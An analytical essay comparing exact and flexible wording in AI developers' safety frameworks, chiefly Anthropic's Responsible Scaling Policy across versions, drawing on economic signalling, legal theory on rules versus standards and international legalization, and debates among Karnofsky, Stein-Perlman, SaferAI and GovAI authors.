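Critics and customers can object to a breach only if they can recognise one. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can keep its word by discussing one briefly. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a non-profit's scorecard of AI developers, the reviewers complained that the frameworks "have weak teeth". They said that quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority were sometimes missing.

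A demanding goal doesn't solve this problem. Anthropic's ASL-4 security standard is supposed to protect model weights from theft by states, which is about as strict as such a promise gets. The post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* judged that without more of a plan, the standard is no better than "trust us". Outsiders have no intermediate steps to check, so they would learn that the standard had failed only after the weights were stolen.

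Exact terms also help readers notice when a company weakens its text. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind described one threshold for AI research as substantially accelerating progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 refers instead to "historical rates" and gives no figure. Stelling and colleagues could point to the missing number. If version 2.0 had also said "historical rates", they would have had no change in wording to cite, even if the company had privately doubled the acceleration it would tolerate.

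Even so, outsiders learned that Anthropic had finished a round of tests three days late only because Anthropic told them.

Employees are better placed to see a breach, and exact wording gives them something to cite. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 90% for its promises to staff who report breaches and gave Microsoft and xAI 75%, while eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. But an employee can report noncompliance only where the policy requires something. In February 2025, xAI's framework committed the company to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases. By August the wording was "we may notify". An employee who saw managers keep quiet could have reported a breach under the February text but not under the August one. At Anthropic, an employee can't settle what an ambiguous clause means, because since version 2.0 of the policy the Responsible Scaling Officer or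 the chief executive decides.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how often staff use a framework this way, because an employee who stopped a release by quoting it would normally do so in private.

A pass mark chosen beforehand also prevents some motivated reasoning, the tendency to find good arguments for what one already wants to do. A company that writes a threshold two years early has no particular product depending on it. Once the results are in, the people judging them know what a delay would cost. They can ask whether the test was too harsh, whether the tasks were unrealistic, or whether a real attacker would have got this far. Honest people can answer each question in favour of release and reach a decision that none of them would have endorsed in advance.

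In a separate LessWrong discussion, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a commenter applied this argument to version 2.0. The commenter said that the chief executive reviews the evidence and is "hugely incentivized" to deploy, because holding a model back might endanger the company. The commenter accepted that some flexibility was warranted but found the new text "almost maximally flexible". The critic's later retraction concerned the tests in version 1.0 and does not affect the point about the chief executive's incentives.

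An exact pass mark can also shift pressure onto the test itself. If a model must score below 50%, a team that wants to release it can choose harder tasks or put less effort into elicitation, perhaps without noticing. To prevent this, the developer has to specify the test as exactly as the pass mark.

### When an exact promise is a signal

The argument so far is that exact wording restrains a company whatever its intentions. Readers often also infer that a company willing to write exact promises must mean to keep them.

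The economist Michael Spence showed in the 1970s when an inference like this is sound. In his model of the job market, employers cannot see which applicants are able, but able people find it easier to get a degree. If the difference is large enough, only they think a degree is worth the effort, and employers can rely on it as a sign of ability even if its holders learned nothing. This is called costly signalling, and it works when the signal is too hard to send to be worthwhile for those who would like to fake it. Thomas Schelling, another economist, had earlier studied how people make threats and promises believable by giving up options. In the classic case, an army burns the bridge behind it, and the enemy then expects it to fight because it cannot retreat.

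An example with invented numbers shows how both ideas apply to safety frameworks. A company gains 10 units of goodwill by signing a framework and loses 20 if a breach becomes public. An insincere company intends to break its promise as soon as keeping it becomes inconvenient. Outsiders discover 80% of breaches if the text is exact and 30% if it is vague.

| What the company signs | Expected cost to an insincere company | Benefit minus cost | Does it sign? |
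|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text, no revision possible | 80% × 20 = 16 | −6 | No |
| Vague text, no revision possible | 30% × 20 = 6 | +4 | Yes |
| Exact text, revision possible for 5 | 5 | +5 | Yes |

A sincere company signs either text if keeping the promise costs it less than 10, the benefit of signing. An insincere company avoids the exact text if the chance of discovery is above 50%, because the expected penalty is then more than half of 20 and exceeds the benefit. If nobody can revise the text, an exact framework therefore attracts only sincere companies, while a vague one attracts both kinds.

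In the third row, precision no longer works as a signal. If the company can rewrite the clause for 5 before it has to act on it, it signs, gets the goodwill, and revises in time. It would do the same with the vague text, since 5 is also less than 6. It gains 5 in either case, so an observer learns nothing about its intentions from the wording it chose. Precision is a signal only if revision also costs more than 10, which keeps insincere companies from signing.

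The example also assumes that the company will eventually have to keep its promise. A company that sees only a one-in-four chance of ever building a model that reaches the threshold faces an expected cost of a quarter of 16, or 4, and so signs the exact text. Stelling and colleagues found that a company outside the leading five developers had the best score on 24 of their 65 criteria. The leaders might have something to learn from these companies, but Stelling and colleagues also suggest that ambitious promises may be easier to publish when there is less pressure to carry them out. A chief executive who sincerely believes that dangerous models will never arrive also expects never to have to carry out the promise.

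A company's board can change its framework without anyone else's permission. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observed that Anthropic can change the contents of its 2026 text at any time, so "the central principle is trust". He expected Anthropic mostly to do what it believed was right, but he saw little in the document that would require it to do anything else.

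Revising a framework hurts a company mainly through its reputation, and the harm is smaller if nobody notices the change or readers can't tell what it means. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI and Google DeepMind both loosened parts of their frameworks without clear justification, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies were learning or backsliding. The researchers contrast this with Anthropic's version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause unilaterally but came with a long public explanation. Defenders of precision can fairly reply that exact wording makes a revision more damaging and more likely to be noticed, because critics can quote the old number beside the new phrase, as SaferAI did in 2024. But the harm from a non-profit's lower rating may not come close to outweighing the benefit of an earlier release.

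A company with an escape clause may not even need to revise its commitments. Campos called METR's version the "white knight clause" and thought it nullified commitments, since every developer considers itself one of the good ones. He was glad that Anthropic had adopted only a weaker form in 2023. Anthropic's 2024 clause, which an ordinary competitor can trigger, is closer to METR's version.

Under California's SB 53, a developer can also be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A regulator could more easily prove a violation of a precise clause than of a vague one. But this gives developers a reason to write vague clauses, or to loosen precise ones before they apply.

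### SaferAI's main example

To illustrate the loss of precision, Papadatos compared version 1.0's definition of ASL-3, a 50% success rate on the autonomy tasks, with version 2.0's, the AI R&D threshold. He concluded that quantitative tests no longer defined the thresholds.

The comparison wrongly treats the AI R&D threshold as a replacement for the old trigger. The AI R&D threshold was new, the old trigger became the autonomy checkpoint, and Anthropic treats the two changes separately in the changelog. SaferAI's pairing made it look as though Anthropic had replaced an easy, measurable test with a much harder and vaguer one. A reply on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* gives a similar reading, saying that the AI R&D threshold was now "much higher".

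The new threshold does include a number, as Papadatos himself noted: a thousandfold yearly increase in effective compute. But this number is hard to use. Stein-Perlman pointed out that nobody measures effective compute directly. Researchers infer it from noisy benchmark results. If Anthropic waited until it had observed a thousandfold increase over the past year, progress would by then be even faster. If computing power keeps growing 4.2-fold a year, doubling the overall pace would also require the yearly gain from better methods to rise from about 8.4-fold to about 290-fold. On the logarithmic scale that researchers use for such growth, methods would have to improve at 2.7 times their old pace to double the overall pace. The other half of the threshold, full automation of a junior researcher's job, refers to "representative tasks" and has no pass mark.

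The same reply agreed with some of SaferAI's other complaints. It found that the weapons threshold was not really weaker, except perhaps in leaving out moderately sophisticated groups, and that the deployment safeguards were weaker, though not hugely. It found the security standard no weaker, but both versions quite vague. On the central charge, it accepted that the new policy was vaguer, but noted that the old one had never really defined its thresholds and safeguards precisely.

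SaferAI would have had a better example in the checkpoint that replaced the old autonomy trigger. The change replaced a duty to stop training with a duty to test further and report on progress. Critics could identify this large reduction in what Anthropic promised to do because the 2023 clause had tied a number to a consequence.

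## The case that early precision forces rewrites

In 2023 Anthropic set an exact pass mark for autonomous replication. Thirteen months later it decided that models at that level did not need ASL-3 safeguards after all. People who defend flexible wording expect rewrites like this whenever a company commits to specifics before it understands the risk.

The fullest statement of this case is Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), an essay on LessWrong. Karnofsky had worked with METR on the original if-then idea. He joined Anthropic full time in January 2025, began pushing for a different kind of policy a month later, and led the drafting of version 3.0, in which the company gave up its pause commitment. The essay gives his own views, which largely overlap with the reasons Anthropic published the same day.

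Karnofsky argues that a rigid commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing later if the company foresaw the future correctly, but harder to do the right thing if it didn't. He therefore thinks a company should promise less when it is less sure of finding wording that will still be good in a few years. He accepts that vague policies leave more room for motivated reasoning, but now thinks binding commitments are harder to get right than he once believed.

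### Tests that stop being informative

When Anthropic wrote its first framework, language models were essentially chat programs. By 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on a computer, which opened new routes to harm. The old tests also became less useful. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the biology tests that staff can run quickly. The results therefore no longer provide evidence that the models are safe, though they don't prove that the models are dangerous either.

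Anthropic looked for better evidence and supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A developer that had promised in 2023 to base its decision on a particular set of test questions would now have to rely on an uninformative test or rewrite the promise.

But a company can commit to a precise procedure for replacing old tests. Anthropic found it impractical to take each new test to its board, but it could have adopted a faster procedure, such as having an outside reviewer approve each new test before anyone ran it on the model. It would then still have set its pass mark before seeing the results.

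Anthropic also says that its thresholds proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some of the ambiguity was in the wording, since the 2024 weapons threshold depended on whether a model helped "significantly". Defining "significantly" as, say, doubling a novice's chance of success would have made the wording more precise, but the company would still have needed a slow and expensive trial to measure the effect.

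### The grey zone

METR's original proposal relied on tests to show a developer when its models had become dangerous. Karnofsky now thinks this was too optimistic, and describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer make a good case that risk is low but cannot persuade others that it is high. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly that the biological risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

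This makes it hard to place a threshold. Karnofsky had imagined a single threshold that a company would reach early enough to avoid endangering the public, but late enough for a call for worldwide action to have a chance. If the grey zone is wide, no such threshold exists. A company that pauses on entering the zone has little evidence to persuade others to pause. If it waits until the evidence is persuasive, it may have exposed the public to serious risk for years. Nobody knew in 2023 how wide the zone would be.

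He expects that a company pausing alone, in the political conditions of early 2026, would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff. It might also lose influence, because a call for everyone to slow down is more credible from a company in the lead. He doesn't rule out a pause, and has a private document on the circumstances that would justify one. But he doubts he could turn it into a reliable promise, because so much depends on the politics at the time and on who would find the evidence convincing.

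A critic in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* thought that the grey zone called for more caution. The critic argued that if nobody can measure the risk well, no company can know that it is acting safely, yet Anthropic had responded to the difficulty of drawing red lines by removing them. A company can write a clear rule for the grey zone. Version 2.0 did this by counting a model as past a threshold unless Anthropic could make the case that it was not. Karnofsky objects that a company following such a rule alone would do little good. That is a judgement about competitors and politics, and it would apply equally to a vague promise to pause.

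The judgement is open to dispute. Williams and Freund, who ended up fairly positive about version 3.0, think a pause would have been a credible signal and could have prompted others to act. They don't expect the same reaction if a company publishes a report admitting unacceptable risk and releases the model anyway. Another commenter on Karnofsky's essay complained that AI companies treat political will as something outside their control, even though their leaders' public statements help create it.

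### Meeting the letter of a requirement

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, if a ministry judges schools by their exam results, teachers spend more time on exam technique, and the results become a worse measure of what pupils know.

Karnofsky fears that staff who think a safety requirement is unreasonable may work hard to satisfy its wording and lose sight of its purpose. Much of this work also falls to the employees who care most about safety, and it can keep them from projects they consider more important. If a measure hurts the business a lot but reduces risk only a little, other colleagues may turn against safety work in general. He therefore wants as much risk reduction as possible for each unit of "business pain".

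Karnofsky's main example is the ASL-3 security standard. To meet it, Anthropic concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which make it harder to copy out a file as large as a model's weights. He considers this a reasonable bet. But he worries that the company neglected less exciting improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack, and he is no longer sure that protecting the weights should have come first. He accepts some responsibility, because he had pressed for it himself.

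This example is weak evidence against exact wording. Since version 2.0, the standard had been a general aim rather than a list of controls, and the staff disagreed about what it meant. Some thought it required that even a skilled employee with authorised access be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time they had. Others thought it did not cover such people, and he believes that on that reading the company would probably have complied even without the limits on outgoing data. A more exact standard would have settled the question. The staff may have focused too narrowly because the standard singled out one asset, but a loosely worded standard can do that too.

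A company can also satisfy the letter of a flexible policy, for example by publishing a long risk report that contains little of use. Karnofsky concedes that nothing in version 3.0 forces Anthropic's reports to be good, and he is counting on outsiders to compare them with other companies' reports. He also recalls that after Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025, colleagues often reminded staff who considered changing a safeguard that they would have to explain the change in the next update. A duty to explain can evidently restrain people without forbidding anything, although his own account is the only source for this case.

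### Pressure on the verdict

Before version 3.0, Anthropic had two thresholds ahead of it, CBRN-4 for weapons and AI R&D-5 for AI research. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching them within two years. If the company declared that a model had crossed one, it would need safeguards that Karnofsky didn't think it could have ready, so it would have to pause or slow down. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models hadn't crossed the thresholds, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

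A calculation shows how a burdensome consequence can affect even an honest judgment. Suppose staff think the probability that a model has crossed a threshold is *p*. If they wrongly declare that it has, the company suffers a needless loss *C*. If they wrongly declare that it hasn't, the result is a harm *H*. Declaring a crossing has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *C*, and not declaring one has an expected loss of *p* × *H*, so they should declare a crossing when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*).

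Let *H* be 9. If the consequence is an extra filter that costs 1, the staff should declare a crossing when its probability is above 10%. If the consequence is a long pause that costs 81, they should wait until the probability is above 90%. At 50%, they should therefore declare a crossing if it triggers the filter but not if it triggers the pause. In the grey zone, the probability may stay between 10% and 90% for years.

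Karnofsky's remedy is to stop an unwelcome verdict from automatically triggering a pause, which he argues would let staff describe the risk more honestly. But the critic who had complained about red lines thought that pressure on staff to play down risks should make people doubt whether Anthropic can govern itself, and that the company had responded by committing to even less. Karnofsky replied that he had meant psychological pressure, like the reluctance anyone feels to admit a mistake, not pressure from executives.

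This reply doesn't explain how a more flexible policy would protect the decision to release a model. The company still earns money by releasing it, so the same pressure may affect the next judgement, such as whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Williams and Freund saw a similar problem with the old escape clause. If Anthropic had kept its pause commitment and relied on the clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Under version 3.0, the company weighs risks against benefits in its reports, but another commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* pointed out that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer don't have to follow the result.

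A developer could also protect the verdict by having someone with no stake in the release judge the evidence. A pause would hurt the company as much as before, but that person would not share the loss.

### Targets out of reach

Karnofsky has concluded that a forcing function works best when the goal is ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial, by which he means that it should still look like a good use of effort if circumstances change. He thinks Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks turned out to be ambitious and achievable, while security against hostile states was not achievable. He isn't sure the jailbreak defences were the best use of the effort.

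In its report on model weights, RAND graded security by the attackers it should stop. The highest grade, Security Level 5, requires stopping top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations. RAND called this "currently not possible" and thought a company would probably need help from the national security community to achieve it. Anthropic quotes this to show how hard it might be for a company to meet the higher levels of Anthropic's old framework on its own. Anthropic could have defined those levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the spirit of the policy. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to make the company secure against states within two years unless it pauses development, possibly for years, or restricts its models enough to have a similar effect.

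Karnofsky reports that the urgency of the ASL-3 work disappeared when staff began to prepare for ASL-4, whose goals were "daunting and abstract". The staff could gamble on long shots, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. He compares them to a runner who finishes a five-kilometre race faster by trying for a personal record than for a world record. Anthropic introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public but non-binding goals, with version 3.0. The drafters asked the people who would do the work whether each goal was feasible, and tried to imagine circumstances in which the company would regret setting it.

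The RAND quotation does not establish that Anthropic's old ASL-4 security standard was out of reach. Williams and Freund equate that standard with RAND's Security Level 4, one grade below the level that RAND called impossible. Karnofsky may still be right that Level 4 was unachievable in the time available. But the ASL-4 goal was not precise, and Karnofsky expects the Roadmap to motivate people better partly because its goals are more specific. His experience with ASL-4 is a good argument against promising the unreachable, but it doesn't support looser wording.

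Oliver Habryka, whose organisation runs LessWrong, argues in the comments that Anthropic could have known this from the start. He says he repeatedly told its employees that they would not achieve security against state-backed hackers, but nearly all of them dismissed the warning, and many people told him he didn't understand cybersecurity. When Karnofsky first promoted these policies, he too thought this kind of security was unachievable if very powerful AI arrived soon. But he expected companies to resist goals they could not meet, and he saw value in agreeing on what would be desirable. If both men remember correctly, Anthropic had to drop the promise not only because it later learned something new, but also because it had ignored doubts that people already held.

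### What a rewrite costs

Karnofsky had always thought of the first RSP as a draft to improve on. He was frustrated that many people treated it as a "sacred cow" and saw any loosening as dishonourable. If he had expected this, he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version. He wants readers to judge each revision on its merits, and not to assume a change is bad just because it loosens an earlier promise. He thinks revisions should meet some resistance, but less than this one, which took him about a year.

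Habryka objects to how people at Anthropic had described the RSP. He reports that employees told him more than a dozen times that it bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus has his crew do to him in the *Odyssey* so that he cannot follow the Sirens' song. Habryka compares Anthropic to a website that promises never to share private messages, then shares them after invoking a clause that lets it change its privacy policy. Karnofsky agrees that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression of a binding commitment. But he has seen few specific examples of who promised what, and he maintains that the original plan never depended on a company pausing alone.

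A commitment adds little if a company keeps it only when it would have done the same thing anyway. One commenter illustrated this with nuclear deterrence. A country's threat to retaliate can prevent an attack only if the enemy believes the country would carry it out even when retaliation no longer helped. Similarly, a credible promise to pause might have made competitors more careful. According to the commenter, Anthropic's promise was not credible, so its failure doesn't show that a credible one would have failed too. Karnofsky replies to this kind of argument that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity. If he is right, even a credible promise would not have restrained those companies.

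### Rules and standards

Lawmakers face a similar choice between rules and standards. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) is an economic analysis of when they should use each. Kaplow distinguishes the two by whether the law's content is set before or after people act. A speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard, because a court decides after an accident what reasonable care would have been. Rules usually take more effort to write, since lawmakers have to work out the answer in advance, but standards usually take more effort to apply, since drivers have to guess what a court would decide and courts have to decide case by case.

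Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 per case to apply, while a standard costs 10 to write and 10 per case to apply. For *n* cases, the rule costs 100 + *n* and the standard costs 10 + 10*n*. The two cost the same at ten cases, and beyond that the rule is cheaper. If lawmakers get the rule wrong and have to write it three times, it costs 300 + *n* and becomes cheaper than the standard only after about 32 cases.

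Rules therefore work well where similar cases come up often and lawmakers understand them well. Speed limits apply to millions of journeys, whereas a developer may cross a particular capability threshold only once. The developer also has to spend a lot to work out where the threshold should be, and may have to do so again when models or tests change. On this reasoning, a standard suits a rare and novel risk better than a rule does, and Anthropic was right in 2024 to replace some of its fixed pass marks with affirmative cases.

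The comparison is less favourable because courts are independent of the drivers they judge, whereas in a voluntary framework the company judges itself. Kaplow also assumes that compliance costs are public knowledge, but an AI developer knows more than outsiders about both its costs and its models, and can use that advantage to argue for a lenient reading. Finally, courts develop standards by looking at harm that has already happened, which is not a safe way to learn what reasonable care requires when the harm could be an engineered pandemic.

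The number of cases a rule applies to also depends on which activity it covers. A company may cross a threshold once, but it tests models, writes reports and approves releases repeatedly, so an exact rule for these activities may soon justify the effort of writing it.

In a later encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), Kaplow separates the timing of a command from its level of detail. A company could write a crude rule early with little effort, such as requiring outside review of every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The rule would cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. These errors may be tolerable if the rule triggers a review, but much less so if it triggers a long pause.

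### Insincere companies and interested ones

A framework passes Bowman's LeCun test if it would still work in the hands of someone who doubts the danger. Karnofsky doesn't think this was ever a good goal. He thinks nobody understands these risks well enough to write instructions that would make an unwilling company safe, and anyone who tried would end up with overly rigid commitments. He also doubts that such a company would obey them. If it had signed only to look good, the commitments would have little effect until they became a serious burden, and the company would then abandon them. He expects that the public would find the commitments unreasonable and that safety frameworks in general would lose credibility.

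He once hoped that companies would compete to write the best policies. Now he hopes that committed employees at some companies will do good work, and that other companies will feel pressure to match what outsiders can see of it. This requires outsiders to respond to what companies do, not only to the text of their policies. One commenter was sceptical because investors and governments mostly push for speed, and some companies seem to have driven out staff who cared about safety.

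A sincere company may also change when it gets a new chief executive or runs short of money. An exact promise would be most useful then, but not if the new leadership could rewrite it.

Karnofsky argues for flexibility as an employee of Anthropic, which benefits commercially from having more freedom. In 2023 he disclosed that he was married to the company's president and had a financial interest in it through her. One reader of his essay was astonished that so few of the long replies mentioned such conflicts of interest. These conflicts don't make his arguments wrong, and he admits some things that reflect badly on Anthropic, including the pressure on its risk assessments. But much of his evidence concerns events inside the company that outsiders cannot check.

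Williams and Freund, who do not work for Anthropic, largely accept its reasons. They think a company should admit its constraints rather than retain a commitment it will not follow. But they list inexpensive commitments that Anthropic could have added, such as minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. A company that promises a minimum budget may later wish it had spent the money differently, but it can make the promise without predicting what its models will be able to do or how they will be tested. The argument against early precision is therefore a weak reason to omit such a promise.

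## The case for being precise about some parts only

A company can promise some things exactly without knowing what its next models will be able to do, such as a minimum budget, who reviews a decision to release a model, how long the reviewers have, and how the company may change its own rules. Supporters of selective precision want exact wording for these promises. They accept general wording for future thresholds and safeguards, provided that someone other than the developer judges whether the developer has met them. They care less about how many figures a framework contains than about which parts are exact and who interprets the rest.

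### Obligation, precision and delegation

A similar idea appears in older research on international agreements, which usually no higher authority can enforce. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes such agreements along three dimensions. Obligation means that a rule legally binds the parties. Precision means that the rule defines unambiguously what they must, may or must not do. Delegation means that third parties, such as courts, have authority to interpret and apply the rule and to settle disputes about it.

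Each dimension can be high or low regardless of the others. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to any outside body. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East-West agreement on security, is moderately precise, but its parties made clear that it was not legally binding. The US Sherman Antitrust Act is binding but vague. It prohibits "conspiracies in restraint of trade" and leaves the courts to decide what those are.

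Abbott and colleagues think that combining vague rules with a strong judge is a common and effective way to deal with uncertainty. The founders of the European Economic Community used exact and general rules together. They knew that firms would try to fix prices, so they prohibited price-fixing by name. They also added a general ban on agreements that distort competition, because they could not foresee every harmful agreement. The European courts, the Commission and the Council gradually worked out the details of that ban.

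In the same article, Abbott and colleagues think precision matters more where delegation is low. In most areas of international relations, courts are weak or absent, so states usually interpret the vague rules that are supposed to govern them, and no legislature can overturn a self-serving reading. An AI company that interprets its own safety framework is in much the same position. If the company makes the wording more general without giving outsiders any authority to interpret the framework, it gains discretion.

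Abbott and colleagues add that a precise rule does not always constrain more than a vague one. Drivers who normally do 50 miles per hour won't slow down for a limit of 55, but they might for a sign saying "drive slowly". The sign works only if they read it in good faith, and Abbott and colleagues expect that general wording will usually give people room for convenient interpretations.

The table places three versions of Anthropic's RSP on the three dimensions.

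| Dimension | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.0 (2024) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Voluntary. A promise to pause, with an exception for extreme emergencies. | Voluntary. A promise to pause, with a wider exception. | Voluntary. A promise to keep existing safeguards. Promises to delay depend on competitors. |
| Precision | Exact figures for autonomy tests, general terms for misuse. | More general tests and safeguards, more exact procedures. | General terms for most future safeguards, exact rules for reports and reviews. |
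| Delegation | No outside judge. | A yearly outside review of procedure. | The same yearly review, and outside comment on some risk reports. |

Legal obligation is low in all three versions because Anthropic adopted each one voluntarily. But Abbott and colleagues also rank promises by how firmly the parties word them, from unconditional duties to contingent ones to statements that deny any intention to be bound. Version 3.4 contains nearly the whole range. Anthropic promises unconditionally to maintain certain safeguards, "aims" to have outsiders review its reports, and describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as "not hard commitments".

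An appendix keeps a conditional form of the pause commitment. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The delay would last until Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if all its close competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. In other cases, it would "strongly consider" pausing.

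Anthropic judges for itself whether any of these conditions holds. Arms control treaties often similarly let a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Abbott and colleagues contrast this with the European human rights convention, where a court supervises the exceptions and so limits how broadly governments can interpret them.

Delegation has increased somewhat since 2023. Under version 3.4, outside reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals who do the work may have no close personal relationship with anyone there. They see a report with almost nothing blacked out and can publish what they like about it, except confidential details. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the choice of reviewers and can also demand a review.

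If the Trust has not commissioned a review, Anthropic has to commission one only if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out information that readers need to assess its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether the model is that capable. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide what to do, whatever the reviewers write. Between 2023 and 2026, Anthropic made its commitments considerably less technically precise but let others do only a little of the judging.

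### Which parts to make exact

Stein-Perlman's review of version 2.0 comes close to the selective position. Because he accepted general standards for safeguards, he considered the procedural checks "super important". One weakness he found was Anthropic's promise to take account of other organisations' test results "when available", which does not oblige it to make any available.

In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Stein-Perlman thought a full assessment every six months was enough for the time being. Once models came closer to being dangerous, he would no longer be comfortable with a company that had tested an earlier version within the past six months but not the final model. He also noted that testing before every release delays the release, which gives the developer a reason to rush the tests. A rule about timing may therefore need a second rule about thoroughness, which is harder to write.

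A company can also promise never to weaken safeguards it already has. Under version 3.4, Anthropic will "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. These include filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers (AI systems that screen users' questions and the model's answers), access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the filters, and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. Anthropic may replace any of these with something equally good. Because the safeguards already exist, the company doesn't have to guess whether it can build them, which avoids the difficulty Karnofsky had with security against hostile states.

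A commitment to a minimum level of protection still has to specify how that level is measured. Suppose a filter stops 98 of the 100 attacks known in 2025. Two years later it still stops those 98, but only 60 of 100 new ones. The filter is as robust as it was, but users are now much more likely to get past it. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot make guarantees against attackers who keep adapting. The company also decides how high the minimum is. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

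It is also unclear what happens if a safeguard falls below the floor. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic might or might not pause if it could not meet its unconditional commitments. A more general rule in version 3.4 lets the company depart from the safeguards described in its risk reports if it tracks and reports the change, though it should try hard to avoid a lasting and significant increase in risk. A company may hesitate to introduce a safeguard that it can never remove. Economists have modelled when a one-sided limit, such as a floor, is the best compromise between commitment and flexibility.

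A company can publish a detailed plan for work that is too uncertain to promise, without binding itself to the plan. Stein-Perlman welcomed Anthropic's non-binding description of its ASL-3 plans, writing that a company that won't commit to particular measures "should totally still share" what it intends to do. Abbott and colleagues point to a similar example from governments, Agenda 21. This 1992 programme for environment and development is remarkably detailed, although its drafters clearly did not mean it to be legally binding. Abbott and colleagues presume that supporters expected the detail to give it more political weight.

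The Frontier Safety Roadmap is such a plan. Anthropic promises to report whether it reaches each goal, to keep old Roadmaps online, and to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal merely because the company could not meet it. Outsiders can compare the old and new texts, but they have to rely on the company's explanation of why a goal changed. A plan can be more exact than a commitment because missing a goal has milder consequences, which also means that the plan constrains the company less.

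The rules for changing a framework matter most, since they determine how long every other exact clause will last. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called such rules secondary rules, which settle how a community recognises, changes and applies the primary rules that tell people what to do. Anthropic's secondary rules have been fairly exact since 2023, but they are easy to satisfy because they require little beyond board approval and timely publication.

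A stricter rule could be just as short. For example, a company could promise that no loosening of its policy will take effect for 90 days, or while it is assessing a model that the change would affect, and that the Trust must agree to the change. The company could write this rule without knowing anything about future models. The rule would also make it harder to gain goodwill from an exact promise and then withdraw the promise just before it becomes inconvenient. The main drawback is that the company would have to keep following a mistaken rule for three months. An exception for changes that tighten the policy would be easy to write, though people would sometimes disagree about which changes qualify.

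### GovAI's suggestions

Williams and Freund propose several such additions to version 3.0, including minimum staffing or investment for the Roadmap's safety goals and a requirement that the board approve the deployment of any model above a certain level of capability. They expect these commitments to place little burden on the company and make it noticeably more accountable.

Anthropic's estimate of security staffing in version 2.0 was loose because it included "security-adjacent work", a phrase that a company could stretch to cover many jobs. A spending minimum has the same weakness unless the company also defines what counts towards it and lets an accountant check.

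Under version 3.4, the board and the Trust must both approve a risk report if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers already pose similar risks. Williams and Freund propose a simpler trigger, which is whether the model is above a stated capability level. An outsider could check this more easily than whether an argument played "a major role" in a decision, at least if the company defined the level by something measurable. The board is hardly an independent judge of a release that earns the company money, but the directors would have to put their names to the decision. Under the usual procedure, they only hear about it afterwards.

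Williams and Freund also worry that Anthropic is "grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and chooses what to leave out of its public reports. Anthropic replies that no well-established organisations exist to review such reports. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could help create these organisations by committing in advance to work with them, because potential reviewers would then know they had a customer. This is a useful answer to the employee who had called outside auditing "a fabricated option", since a company can make an exact promise to pay for a service and share information with its providers before the service exists.

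### Following the procedure while risk rises

A company can keep every procedural promise and still become more dangerous. It can publish its reports on time, give them to the required number of employees and pass its yearly review, while each report describes a higher risk than the last. Because the review covers only procedure, a reviewer who found perfect compliance would learn very little about whether the models were safe.

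Exact deadlines can also depend on loose judgements. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. Suppose staff start using such a model on 1 March, but the company does not determine this until 1 June. It can publish on 1 July, four months after the risk began, and still meet the deadline. If the 30 days ran from the first internal use, the company could not delay the deadline by taking longer to decide, but it would have to write more reports on harmless models.

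Outside reviewers can make up for some of this, but they need something to judge against. For automated AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their models won't significantly increase the risk of catastrophe. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and reviewers may differ just as much. Antitrust courts faced a similar problem but could rely on earlier decisions. AI reviewers have few earlier cases, and they may not have decades to build up precedents because a dangerous model may arrive soon.

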